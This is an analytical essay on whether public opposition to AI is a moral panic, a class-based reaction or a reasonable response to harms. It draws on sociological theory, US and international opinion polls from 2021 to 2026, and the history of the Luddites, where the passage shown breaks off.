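# The public backlash against AI: moral panic, class-based reaction or reasonable response to harms

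## What the three explanations claim and what each predicts

The backlash against artificial intelligence (AI) is the organized or widely shared opposition to the technology that has grown in the United States and several other countries since 2023. People have told pollsters they distrust AI, protested, refused to use AI products, voted against it and, in a few cases, carried out attacks. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) lists some recent episodes: San Francisco, New York State and Thailand have paused the construction of data centers, students have booed mentions of AI at graduation ceremonies, and activists threw acid-filled balloons at a data center site in Amsterdam.

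Commentators explain this opposition in three ways. Grady and Castro (2023), in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, saw a "tech panic" about generative AI, the systems that produce text, images and music on request, and advised lawmakers to hold off on new rules until the hysteria had passed. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) traced public doubt to documented failures, including invented facts, data breaches and face recognition that works less well on people who are not white. Other writers explain the opposition by class, arguing that people resist AI because of what it does to their place in society, as defined by income, education, occupation and ownership.

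### Moral panic and technology panic

The sociological term "moral panic" is the subject of Cohen's *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), which studied how Britain reacted in the 1960s to the Mods and Rockers, two youth groups whose fights at seaside resorts were heavily covered in newspapers. In Cohen's account, a moral panic starts when "a condition, episode, person or group of persons" comes to look like a threat to a society's values and interests. Cohen calls the person or group that is blamed a folk devil. The mass media present the threat in a stereotyped form, editors, bishops and politicians take up the cause, and accredited experts offer diagnoses and remedies. The condition then disappears, drops out of view or gets worse. The panic may survive only in folklore, or it may lead to new laws.

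Calling a reaction a moral panic implies that people have exaggerated the problem, not that they have invented it. In the introduction to the 2002 edition, Cohen explained that the exaggeration can be relative to what reliable sources show about the problem itself or relative to other, more serious problems. A reaction can be exaggerated in only one of these senses. For example, a newspaper might report the number of AI-written school essays accurately and still give them ten times the space it gives to children who cannot read.

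Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned Cohen's story into a checklist in their book *Moral Panics* (1994), which Garland, in *On the concept of moral panic*, calls the standard text on the subject. It has five criteria:

- Concern: some reported conduct or event makes people anxious, as polls, press coverage and lobbying can show.
- Hostility: people treat the supposed culprits as folk devils.
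- Consensus: society as a whole, or a large part of it, agrees that the threat is real and serious.
- Disproportion: people take the threat to be much larger than the evidence shows it to be.
- Volatility: the alarm erupts suddenly and can fade as quickly.

Concern, hostility and consensus would also appear in a well-founded campaign, say against asbestos, so it is mainly disproportion and volatility that must distinguish a moral panic. Garland thinks the list leaves out an essential part of Cohen's idea, the moral character of the reaction. Cohen did not count the British alarm over mad cow disease as a moral panic, because people treated it mainly as a technical risk and less as a matter of someone's irresponsibility. Complaints about AI include both technical ones, such as worry about errors in medical software, and moral ones, such as anger at a company for selling software it knew to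 be dangerous.

AI also lacks an obvious folk devil. Cohen held that a successful panic needs a soft target with little power, and he used the Stephen Lawrence case to show how outrage can fall short of a full panic. In 1999 a public inquiry into the murder of Lawrence, a Black teenager in London, found institutional racism in the police. The police could deny or play down the charge, and conservative newspapers helped them. AI companies resemble the police much more than they resemble the Mods, though students and illustrators who use AI are softer targets.

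Luccioni and LaCroix accept the mismatch and describe an inverted panic, in which the heads of AI companies spread the alarm themselves and the folk devil is an imaginary superhuman machine. They argue that company heads do this because a product that could destroy civilization must be powerful and therefore valuable. This argument relies heavily on the companies' motive, which does not show that the alarm is false or that the public got it from them. Luccioni and LaCroix also mention warnings from some of the field's most respected researchers and open letters with thousands of signatures, so company heads cannot be the only source.

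A technology panic is a moral panic about a new technology. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), by the psychologist Amy Orben, begins with the pediatrician Mary Preston, who studied hundreds of children in 1941 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million by 1940. Worry about radio's effect on children has since practically vanished, but Orben found nearly the same worries, including the comparison with drug use, in present-day writing about smartphones and social media.

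Orben explains the repetition by a cycle. Jason Feifer, in a book excerpt published by Future, a site of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, retells it in four stages:

1. A new technology changes the behavior of people whom society sees as vulnerable, usually children, and adults connect the change to some large worry they already have.
2. Politicians take up the issue, because blaming a technology is easier than dealing with structural causes such as inequality.
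3. Scientists turn to the subject, since grants and attention follow it, and design studies that they can finish quickly.
4. The media report the results and politicians act on them while good evidence is still scarce.

Then a newer technology arrives and the cycle restarts. Researchers have no theory that carries over from the previous case. Orben, quoted in a review of *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, adds that "in none of these cases does evidence ameliorate society's concerns". People stop worrying about the old technology because they have started to worry about a new one.

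The Center for Data Innovation (2023), the think tank that published Grady and Castro's report, uses a similar cycle to forecast that fears will rise, peak and then decline as the public gets to know the technology and its benefits. Some psychological evidence supports the predicted decline. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that people with personal experience of an innovation are less inclined to believe that it corrupts the young, though according to the same paper, this finding cannot show that any particular new technology is safe.

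Two things weaken the forecast. The Center's examples (the printing press, the phonograph, early cinema) are technologies whose critics are mostly forgotten, and anyone who generalizes from a list chosen that way will always conclude that fear fades. The Center also wrote in 2023 that the panic over generative AI was entering its most volatile stage, yet by late 2026 opposition to data centers had become an issue in the US midterm elections. This counts against the idea that 2023 was the peak, though it doesn't refute the cycle, which has no fixed length.

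### Three class explanations

"Class" can refer to at least three different mechanisms, and they pick out different opponents.

One mechanism is expected economic loss. People oppose AI because they think it will cut their pay or take their job. Their opposition should then depend on their occupational exposure (an estimate of how many of a job's tasks AI could do or assist with), how easily they could find other work, and whether they own shares that would gain. *From moral panic to pragmatic governance* (2026), which reviews research on AI and employment, reports higher exposure in clerical work and uneven risks by gender and income. A payroll clerk therefore has more reason to object than a roofer who earns the same, so low income alone would not predict opposition. If this mechanism is at work, job guarantees, retraining that leads to jobs, or a share of the profits should soften the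 opposition.

Another version concerns threatened professional status. A profession owes part of its standing to the scarcity of its skill. The same review cites field studies and randomized trials in which generative AI helped less experienced workers most on routine, well-specified tasks, and so narrowed some gaps in performance. That makes long experience worth less, even if salaries stay the same. This version predicts that established, credentialed people will oppose AI, including those whose jobs are safe, and that they will attack colleagues who use it as well as the firms that sell it. Sociologists call such behavior boundary work, meaning what members of a profession say and do to mark who belongs and whose work counts. Advait Sarkar interprets the public shaming of AI users as boundary work.

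In the remaining version, people resent elites and object to who owns AI and who makes decisions about it. According to Brookings, Tom Wheeler predicted in *Techlash* (2023) that rapid innovation and highly concentrated wealth, as in the early twentieth century, would lead the public to demand regulation. The writer Jasmine Sun uses the term AI populism for the view that AI is an elite political project to be resisted. These opponents can come from any occupation, including those that AI barely affects. Their anger should rise when executives gain political favors or public money, and it should fall if AI's ownership changes, even if the technology stays the same.

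A call center worker who fears dismissal but has no professional title to defend would fit the economic version. A tenured historian who cannot lose her post but despises colleagues who write with chatbots would fit the status version. A retired machinist who never uses AI and votes against whatever technology billionaires want would fit the resentment version. A freelance illustrator may fit all three, so it is hard to learn from artists which mechanism is at work.

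The status version predicts more opposition among the highly educated, while resentment of elites may well be stronger among people without degrees. A survey could therefore find no relation between education and opposition even if both effects are real, because they could offset each other.

### What would make opposition reasonable

Opposition to AI is reasonable when it rests on real or credible harms, stays roughly proportionate to them and changes with evidence.

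Evidence of harm means records that someone other than the campaigners and the companies can check, such as electricity bills, payroll data or court findings. It also has to concern the specific thing being objected to. Luccioni and LaCroix point out that people use "AI" to mean statistical methods, particular models and apps, the buildings that house the computers, and future systems that do not exist. Proof that a chatbot harmed a child is very little evidence that translation software is harmful.

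The beliefs, demands and actions in a backlash can each be proportionate or disproportionate. A resident may be right that a data center will raise local electricity prices, and may reasonably ask the council to refuse the permit, but throwing acid at the building site would still be disproportionate.

To pass this part of the test, people must respond both to evidence that AI does harm and to evidence that it doesn't. Opponents who grow more worried after every report of harm, but no less worried when a careful study finds none, fail. So do supporters who are reassured by such studies but no more worried after reports of harm.

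Uncertain but very large harms need separate treatment, because by the time there are records of them it may be too late to act. If a harm of size *L* has probability *p*, and a precaution that would prevent it costs *C*, the precaution pays for itself when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. Suppose there is a 2% chance of damage worth $10 billion. The expected loss is $200 million, so a delay that costs $50 million is worth it, while a ban that costs $5 billion is not. The case for caution is stronger when the harm can't be undone or when a delay would bring better information. The calculation is only as reliable as the estimate of *p*, and a large enough *L* can justify any precaution, so people who ask for caution should give reasons for their probability that others can examine. Cohen asks the same of forecasts in general, which he thinks are open to scrutiny just as past statistics are.

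*From moral panic to pragmatic governance* separates panic from reasonable concern differently, and less convincingly. A table in the paper contrasts AI as a moral panic with AI as a challenge. The panic column includes job displacement, biased student analytics and face recognition that misidentifies people by race. The challenge column lists much the same problems with remedies such as retraining and fairer algorithms. This sorts people by whether they offer a solution, but a man arrested because of a false face match has a reasonable complaint even if he can't say how to fix the software.

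### What each explanation predicts

| | Moral panic | Class-based reaction | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Sudden rise, a peak, then decline through familiarity or boredom | Rises with layoffs, devalued skills or displays of elite power, and lasts as long as they do | Follows harms or credible warnings, often with a delay, and lasts until someone deals with them |
| Who objects | A broad public, especially people with little experience of AI who worry about children or other vulnerable groups | Exposed workers (economic loss), established professionals (status), people far from wealth and power (resentment) | People who bear the harm or know it well, and those whom they persuade |
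| Link to news coverage | Strong, even while harm stays flat | Weak for economic loss and status; stronger for resentment, which feeds on news about the powerful | Only as strong as the link between coverage and actual harm |
| Link to recorded harm | Weak | Strong for harm to one's own group, weak for harm to others | Strong, whoever suffers the harm; where no record can exist yet, a link to credible estimates of risk |
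| Effect of better information | Small while the panic lasts | Large if the information concerns who gains and who loses, small otherwise | Concern rises or falls with the evidence |

Some of these predictions separate the explanations better than others, and timing is one of the weaker ones. Brookings describes a cycle that resembles the panic cycle, in which advocates promise wide benefits from cars, television or the internet, problems accumulate, the public calls for intervention, and lawmakers respond with rules. Concern could also decline at the end of this cycle, because the rules worked. A decline in polled concern therefore doesn't show whether the fear was unfounded unless we also know what happened to the harm in the meantime.

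News coverage is also hard to interpret. People learn about most harms from the news, so both the panic theory and the theory of reasonable response predict that coverage and concern will be correlated. The informative cases are those where coverage surges while harm stays flat, or harm grows while the press ignores it. Researchers have run a Dutch test of the panic theory on news coverage, but counts of newspaper articles can miss some of the ways alarm spreads. Walsh argues in *Social media and moral panics* (2020) that social media let ordinary people help raise an alarm that once had to pass through the mainstream press.

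How people respond to information is probably the sharpest test of the three explanations, at least in principle, because researchers can run it as an experiment. They could give people accurate figures, some reassuring and some alarming, and see whose views change and in which direction.

### Causes and justification

The moral panic and class explanations are about why people came to oppose AI, while the reasonable response explanation is about whether their reasons are good. A reaction can therefore be both class-based and reasonable. For example, if a translator has lost half her commissions since her clients began to use AI, her economic position explains why she objects, and her invoices show that the harm is real. Pointing out that she has a stake in the matter does not refute her opinion.

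Her demands have to be judged separately from her grievance. If translators as a group asked for a ban on machine translation, their grievance would still be reasonable, but the demand might not be, because the ban would protect their incomes while raising costs for hospitals, immigrants and small publishers.

Moral panic is a less clear case because disproportion is one of its five defining criteria. A reaction that turns out to be proportionate was therefore never a moral panic, however suddenly it arose and however much the press stoked it. But people caught up in a real panic may still have sound complaints. Luccioni and LaCroix take roughly this position. They think talk about AI as a single menacing agent resembles a moral panic, but they call the social anxieties behind it "genuine and justified".

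### The objection to the term "moral panic"

Calling a concern a "moral panic" means judging it to be exaggerated, so the term is an easy way to dismiss people. Cohen reports the complaint that liberals and leftists use it to avoid taking public anxieties seriously. He concedes that left-liberal scholars have mostly applied it to conservative causes such as crime, drugs and asylum. In the dispute over AI, others have taken up the term. Grady and Castro go straight from diagnosing a panic to advising lawmakers to pause regulation, which is also what many companies want.

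Critics also object on logical grounds that calling a reaction disproportionate requires a measure of harm that doesn't depend on the opinion of the person applying the label. They doubt that such a measure exists, since fear and damage have no common unit. In *Morální panika a její kritici* (Czech for "Moral panic and its critics"), Slačálek concludes that science cannot judge whether a reaction is proportionate, and that sociologists should rethink the place of proportionality in the concept of moral panic.

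Cohen replies that rough measures are often enough. If we know that about 200 people a year enter a country on false asylum claims, we can use elementary social science to show that it is out of proportion to say bogus asylum seekers are flooding the country. He grants that symbols and emotions do not convert into statistics, and that there is still some tension between asking for a universal measure and admitting that people construct the measurements.

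Goode (2008), in *Moral panics and disproportionality*, defends the concept of moral panic more aggressively, using the American alarm over LSD in the 1960s as an example. Some critics say both that nobody can compare concern with harm and that the fear of LSD was a rational response to a real danger. Goode answers that these claims contradict each other, because the second makes the comparison that the first rules out. This argument works against critics who make both claims, but not against those who make only the first.

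Goode's better argument compares the alarm over LSD with the alarm over other harms. In 1966 the chair of a New Jersey state commission on drugs called LSD a greater threat than the Vietnam War. Alcohol also causes delusions, and it damages fetuses, but it provoked far less outrage. In 1967 *Science* published a study claiming that LSD damages chromosomes, and the news spread across the country. A detailed refutation in 1971 drew far less attention. Goode concludes only that the alarm over LSD exceeded the alarm over things that did as much damage or more, not that LSD was harmless.

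Goode also lists clues to disproportion: atrocity stories that turn out to be false, rare outcomes that people present as typical, and words such as "epidemic", "plague" and "unprecedented". The first two are useful because researchers can check them. The vocabulary is much weaker evidence for AI, because the people selling the technology also call it unprecedented.

In *The Last Moral Panic*, Greco and Brown define moral panic more strictly, as collective behavior that aims to correct a social problem and rests on an irrational belief that exaggerates the threat. Showing that people overestimated a danger is therefore not enough, because a person with little information may make an honest mistake in the first years of a technology.

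Cohen's and Goode's replies work when someone has measured the harm or a comparable one. They help much less with a danger that has no record yet. *From moral panic to pragmatic governance* calls the fear that AI will cause human extinction clearly exaggerated. But Goode could compare LSD with alcohol only because people had used both, and no such comparison exists for machines that nobody has built. The charge of exaggeration therefore depends on an estimate of the probability of extinction, and critics of the fear have to defend their estimate just as people who fear extinction have to defend theirs. An honest measure would also sometimes support the people who are alarmed. Cohen wanted sociologists to expose under-reaction too, and he said he would gladly encourage something like a moral panic about mass atrocities that the public ignores.

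## What surveys show about public opinion of AI, 2021 to 2026

If the backlash is a moral panic, polled concern should rise suddenly, peak and then decline. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization in Washington, has asked Americans about AI often enough to test this. In six surveys since 2021 it asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The full series appears in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026):

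| Survey | More concerned | Both equally | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern jumped 14 points in under eight months, soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, which fits the panic theory. Pew's question was longer in 2021 and described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks (Pew Research Center, 2026). But Pew used identical wording before and after the jump, so a change of question can't explain it.

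Concern has stayed between 50% and 52% for three years, without the decline that Orben's cycle predicts. The move from 50% to 52% is too small to count as a new rise, because the margin of error in 2026 was 1.8 points and two surveys of that size would have to differ by about 2.5 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Three level years are hard to reconcile with the volatility of a moral panic, though the decline could still come.

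A plateau is also a problem for the theory of reasonable response, because AI changed a great deal between 2023 and 2026, and concern based on evidence should have changed too. But the survey question may be too coarse to detect a change, since someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and furious in 2026 would give the same answer both times. The flat total also doesn't show that concern kept rising among people under 30 after it had leveled off among older people.

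### The surveys that worsened in 2026

Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% chose "more harm" in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026.

In this series, alarm about AI fell by almost a quarter between 2023 and 2025, which fit the panic theory well, but by 2026 it had risen almost back to its 2023 level. According to the theory, alarm should fade as people become familiar with a technology. Yet it returned while familiarity was growing, with 70% of Americans calling themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. The timing of concern can no longer test the theory if every return of concern, including the one in 2026, counts as a new panic.

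Opinion worsened on other measures too. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 55% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% eleven months earlier. The share expecting more good fell by 4 points and the share with no opinion fell by 7, so most of the net change came from the undecided. The share expecting more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%. Among Pew's respondents, the share who thought AI would mean fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026.

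Most likely, general unease leveled off in 2023, and expectations about particular harms worsened in 2025 and 2026. This pattern looks more like a response to events, or to news of events, than like fading alarm.

### How wording and sampling change the picture

In 2026 polls, the share of Americans with a negative view of AI ranged from 39% to 57%. Much of that range comes from which answers people could choose. Gallup, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) and YouGov (2026) let people say that the good and bad effects would be equal. Quinnipiac did not, and the results in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) leave no room for a middle answer. NBC News asked registered voters to weigh costs against benefits, as The Washington Times (2026) reported.

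| Poll in 2026 | What people judged | Negative | Positive | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | Impact on society over 20 years | 40% | 16% | 31% |
| NBC News, in The Washington Times, February–March | Costs against benefits | 57% | 34% | None reported |
| YouGov, March | Effects on society | 47% | 16% | 27% |
| Quinnipiac University, March | Harm or good in day-to-day life | 55% | 34% | Not offered |
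| Gallup and Bentley | Harm or good overall | 39% | 9% | 52% |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, October | Good or bad for society | 57% | 42% | None reported |

A middle option seems to draw more people from the positive side. Negative answers outnumber positive ones by more than four to one in the Gallup poll, but by only about 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's. The questions also differ in subject, so wording may not explain the whole difference. Still, headlines in the same spring could accurately have reported that "most Americans" think AI harmful or that "most Americans" see equal harm and good.

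When Quinnipiac asked about concern and excitement separately, 80% of adults said they were very or somewhat concerned and 35% said they were very or somewhat excited. Those figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of adults were both.

Survey results also depend on how respondents are chosen. Pew, Quinnipiac and Ipsos use probability samples, which means they select the people they contact at random. Quinnipiac calls random telephone numbers. Ipsos has recruited its KnowledgePanel from a list of postal addresses since 2009, and this method reaches young adults and minorities better, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Ipsos KnowledgePanel® and 5K Omnibus Methodology* (2026). YouGov relies on people who sign up to take surveys, and ABC News does not accept such opt-in samples as valid and reliable.

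Random selection doesn't guarantee a representative sample, because most people decline. In June 2026, 86% of the panel members Pew invited responded, but Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) puts the cumulative response rate at 3%, counting everyone who refused to join the panel or later left it. Pollsters can weight their data to match the population's age or education, but they can't easily correct for a trait nobody has measured. For example, people who are comfortable with online forms might well have milder views of AI. If the bias is about the same every year, it distorts the measured level of concern more than the trend. Comparisons within one series are therefore safer than comparisons between pollsters.

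### The October 2026 poll: bad for society, less so for me

In an ABC News/*Washington Post*/Ipsos poll published in October 2026, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good. They were almost evenly split on whether AI was good (50%) or bad (49%) for them personally. Seventeen percent thought AI was extremely bad for society, while 2% thought it was extremely good.

Other surveys found similar gaps. In a February 2026 Pew survey, 40% of respondents expected AI to have a negative impact on society, while 31% expected it to have a negative impact on them. An October 2025 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 48.6% of adults considered AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% considered it that risky for the average American.

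Quinnipiac found that 70% of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, while 30% of employed people worried about their own job. These answers don't contradict each other. If AI were certain to eliminate one job in ten, everyone should predict fewer jobs, but only about a tenth of workers would lose theirs. A believer in the panic theory could take the gap as a sign that people absorb frightening stories about society and see little wrong in their own lives, but it would also exist if everyone were perfectly informed.

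The October poll also asked which dangers carry a "high risk" as AI grows:

| Feared outcome | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% | Majority | Majority | Majority |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% | Majority | Majority | Majority |
| People can no longer make their own decisions without AI | 62% | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% | 66% | 57% | 36% |
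| Humans become extinct | 33% | 40% | 34% | 24% |

Extinction, the most dramatic outcome, ranks last, and the two most common fears concern things that security researchers and labor economists can count. If films and doomsday headlines were the main source of the alarm, one would expect a different order. A third of adults see a high risk of extinction, which is still a lot of people, but the poll did not define "high", so one respondent may have meant a 5% chance and another a 60% chance.

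#### Party

Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call AI bad for society (63% to 47%). Most Republicans (57%) said AI was good for them personally, while most Democrats (55%) said it was bad for them. Fox News (2026) found a similar division in an April poll of voters, in which 61% of Democrats and 64% of independents viewed AI unfavorably, while 53% of Republicans viewed it favorably.

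These gaps are modest by the standards of American politics, and some may have little to do with AI. In August 2024, when Joe Biden was president, Pew found that 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Donald Trump, the figures were 61% for Republicans and 74% for Democrats. The partisan gap most likely reversed because people were judging the administration more than its AI policy.

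The Wisconsin researchers concluded from their 2025 survey that AI was not a polarized issue. It is hard to tell whether that has changed, because the polls asked different questions. Republicans are still the political group most inclined to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, but Gallup found that their trust fell from 41% to 35% between 2025 and 2026, the largest drop among the political groups.

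#### Income

In the October poll, similar majorities at every income level saw a high risk that AI would increase inequality, while Republicans and Democrats were 30 points apart. The poll did not find more fear of inequality among people with low incomes, as it might have if people opposed AI because they expected to lose out.

That does not rule out a class-based explanation. Richer and poorer people can agree that AI will widen the gap between them while only the richer ones expect to benefit. In Quinnipiac's poll, 60% of people in households earning under $50,000 expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 41% in households earning over $200,000. The richest group was the only one in which a majority (52%) expected more good. Between $50,000 and $200,000, income made no difference. A Fox News poll found a favorable majority at a lower income threshold, with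 54% of voters in households earning $100,000 or more viewing AI favorably. Income seems to divide people much more over whether AI will be good for them than over how it will affect the distribution of wealth.

Education made a smaller difference in Quinnipiac's poll. Among people without a four-year degree, 58% expected more harm in their daily lives, compared with 51% of graduates. If people opposed AI mainly because it threatened their professional status, graduates should have been more likely to expect harm. There could still be a minority of resentful professionals that these averages don't reveal.

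### More use and more dislike

Pew found that 33% of adults had used a chatbot in 2024 and that 49% used one in February 2026, although the question changed, so the comparison is approximate. The share using ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44%. Over eleven months, Quinnipiac's measure of expected harm rose by 11 points, while the share of adults using AI to research topics rose from 37% to 51% and the share who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%.

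This counts against the Center for Data Innovation's forecast that fear would decline as people became familiar with AI. But the people who have turned against AI are not necessarily those who use it. In YouGov's March poll, 62% of people who had seen others use AI but had never used it themselves expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 47% of all adults. This fits the psychological finding that people with personal experience of an innovation fear it less, although part of the difference must be due to people avoiding a product they already disliked.

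If users are less negative than non-users, the spread of AI should by itself have improved public opinion. For example, if 40% of users and 60% of non-users expect harm, growth in users from a third of the population to half should lower the overall share expecting harm from about 53% to 50%. The share actually rose, so users, non-users or both must have become more negative, by enough to outweigh any improvement from wider use.

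People who say they know more about AI are also more likely to be excited about it and more likely to be very concerned. Among people who told Quinnipiac they knew a great deal about AI, 44% were at least somewhat excited and 50% were very concerned. Among those who said they knew hardly anything, the figures were 12% and 31%. Ignorance therefore cannot be the main source of the most intense concern, unless people who claim to know a great deal are badly mistaken about how much they know.

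People can find chatbots useful and still object to their wider effects, such as job losses. In Pew's February survey, 30% of adults thought chatbots helped their productivity and 5% thought chatbots hurt it.

### Experts and the public

Expert opinion is one possible benchmark for judging whether public fear of AI is exaggerated. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) compared 5,410 adults, surveyed in August 2024, with people who work in or study AI. Among experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Only 15% of experts were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 51% of the public.

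Rossi (2026), in *When experts and the public see AI differently*, reports that the survey included 1,013 experts and that the gap between them and the public was widest, at 30 points, on medical care, school education, the economy and jobs. The two groups agreed more on matters of trust. According to the Benton Institute's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, both were skeptical of AI's role in news and elections, and similar shares of both wanted more control and regulation.

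AI experts are a poor benchmark for most of the fears in question. They know how the systems work and what is likely to come next, but they have chosen careers in AI, many of them profit from its success, and their expertise does not extend to labor markets or child development. Their agreement with the public on regulation is stronger evidence, because they had professional reasons to resist it, and it makes the public demand for rules difficult to dismiss as hysteria.

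Stanford University's 2026 *AI Index* still relied on the 2024 survey for this comparison. Public concern has hardly changed since then, but AI has progressed rapidly in the two years since the experts answered, and their views may have shifted in either direction.

### Outside the United States

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries surveyed. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that across 25 countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. According to IT-Online, a median of 42% felt both equally, and the mainly excited were not the largest group in any country. *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (Axios, 2025) notes that about half of Americans were mainly concerned, a share matched only in Italy, compared with 16% in South Korea.

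Much the same chatbots are available in Seoul and Chicago, so the products alone cannot explain a threefold difference in concern. Their effects may differ between countries, for instance because workers are easier to dismiss in one than in another. People may also differ in how much they trust their government and technology companies.

A Swiss study shows that opinion shifted outside the United States at about the same time. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022, before ChatGPT launched, and 1,488 in July and August 2023, after the launch. A survey company filled quotas for age, gender and language region and weighted the answers to match the Swiss population. Respondents judged whether it was acceptable for an AI system to make seven kinds of decision: detecting fake news, setting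 insurance premiums, granting loans, diagnosing patients, choosing job applicants to interview, ending a medical therapy and releasing prisoners.

Across the seven cases, "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30% of answers. The share who wanted humans to decide without any help from AI rose from 18% to 26%. Acceptance stayed fairly stable among university graduates, while people with less education became more critical. Women's acceptance fell significantly in five of the seven cases, while men's fell significantly only for loans.

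Chatbots don't normally do any of the jobs in the Swiss survey, and banks and insurers scored customers by computer long before ChatGPT. The researchers had also told respondents to think of systems already in use and to disregard superhuman machines from films. So distrust seems to have spread from a new kind of AI to older kinds, as the panic theory would predict. The distrust may also have been a reasonable response to news coverage. The share of Swiss news that mentions AI tripled over the period, and Baumann and colleagues suspect that reports of invented facts and bias contributed to the skepticism. A person who learns that chatbots make things up has some reason to ask harder questions about automated diagnosis. The study can't show which explanation is right because it did not measure what respondents had read, and the researchers doubt that everyone kept to their definition of AI.

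The broadest evidence comes from the World Values Survey. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) uses the survey's provisional data on 40,960 people in 24 country samples, including the United States, Nigeria, Japan and Peru. Interviewers asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Of the 33,803 people who chose one or the other, 57% answered "good" after weighting.

Flanders and Nungsari trained a statistical model to predict these answers from 287 other survey items. Given one randomly chosen person with a favorable view and one with an unfavorable view, the model correctly identified which was which about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best single predictor was whether people thought science and technology make the world better. It was among the leading predictors at least once in every country.

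The finding is unsurprising, because people who think well of technology in general will tend to think well of AI. Removing the question also lowered the model's success rate only slightly, from about 77% to 75%. Flanders and Nungsari found the link strongest in a group of more secular countries that includes the United States, Canada and Japan. They found no clear link in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, although these four countries together had the most favorable opinion of AI.

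Flanders and Nungsari also sorted respondents into eleven groups by values and social position, without using their views on AI. Favorable opinion ranged from 49% in one group of religious traditionalists to 62% in a group of secular individualists, but group membership accounted for only 0.7% of the variation between individuals. Values and social position evidently do not divide people into camps for and against AI. This is a weak test of the class explanations, though, because far more of the items that defined the groups measured values than income or occupation.

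### Why surveys reveal little about motives

People can give the same survey answer for different reasons. A copywriter who has lost her clients, a retired teacher who has watched alarming news reports, and a voter who detests technology billionaires may all tell a pollster that AI will destroy jobs. The copywriter fits the economic version of the class explanation, the teacher perhaps fits a panic, and the voter fits resentment of elites.

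Pollsters also choose the list of fears, so respondents to the October poll could say that AI makes films worse or insults God only if the list included such an item. Respondents may also have different kinds of AI in mind, and few polls specify which kind they mean.

Another difficulty is that people can express an opinion without acting on it. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British research firm Public First, in which just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration. This ranking is better evidence of how much AI matters to people than answers to a yes-or-no question, because respondents had to place AI above other worries. But it doesn't show who would give up a useful product, attend a council meeting or change their vote over AI.

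Experiments could test people's motives more directly. Flanders and Nungsari propose describing the same AI system to everyone while varying who owns it, who deploys it, who benefits and how much control humans keep. If people accept a system run by a public hospital but reject an identical one run by a billionaire's company, they object to the owner. To test whether opposition is a reasonable response to harms, researchers could also vary the system's error rate and see whether opposition falls with it.

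## Earlier backlashes: machine breaking, comic books and genetically modified food

Most of AI's effects still lie ahead, so surveys can't show whether people are right to fear it. Much more is known about how some older technologies turned out. English workers broke textile and farm machines between 1811 and 1832, and the usual explanation is that they were losing their livelihoods. The American campaign against comic books in the 1950s is a standard example of a moral panic. Many scientists call European resistance to genetically modified food irrational, while those who support the resistance call it reasonable caution.

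### What the Luddites attacked

The word "Luddite" now means a person who dislikes technology. The original Luddites were textile workers in the English Midlands and North who smashed machines, mostly between 1811 and 1816, in the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. Randall (2006) shows in *Engines of Mischief* that their quarrels differed by region.

In Nottinghamshire, knitters made stockings on rented frames, and merchants called hosiers paid them by the piece. Some hosiers had begun to use wider frames to make flat cloth for cheap, cut-and-sewn stockings, which took much less skill. Knitters had long used wide frames for other goods without protest, but they objected to the shoddy stockings, the untrained workers and the falling pay. At first they only removed the wires that made a frame work, which disabled it without lasting damage. When they stormed the house of a hosier named Hollingworth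 in November 1811, they smashed the wide frames and spared the standard ones.

The knitters also negotiated. Hosiers agreed to pay them better prices for their work in March 1811 and again late in the year, and both times the attacks died down until the agreement failed. This makes the knitters' opposition hard to describe as blind hatred of machines.

Yorkshire's croppers, who trimmed woolen cloth with heavy hand shears, had less to negotiate about because new shearing frames could replace them altogether. Parliament had also repealed the old laws protecting their trade in 1809. In Lancashire and Cheshire, large crowds attacked factories that used steam looms, often during food riots.

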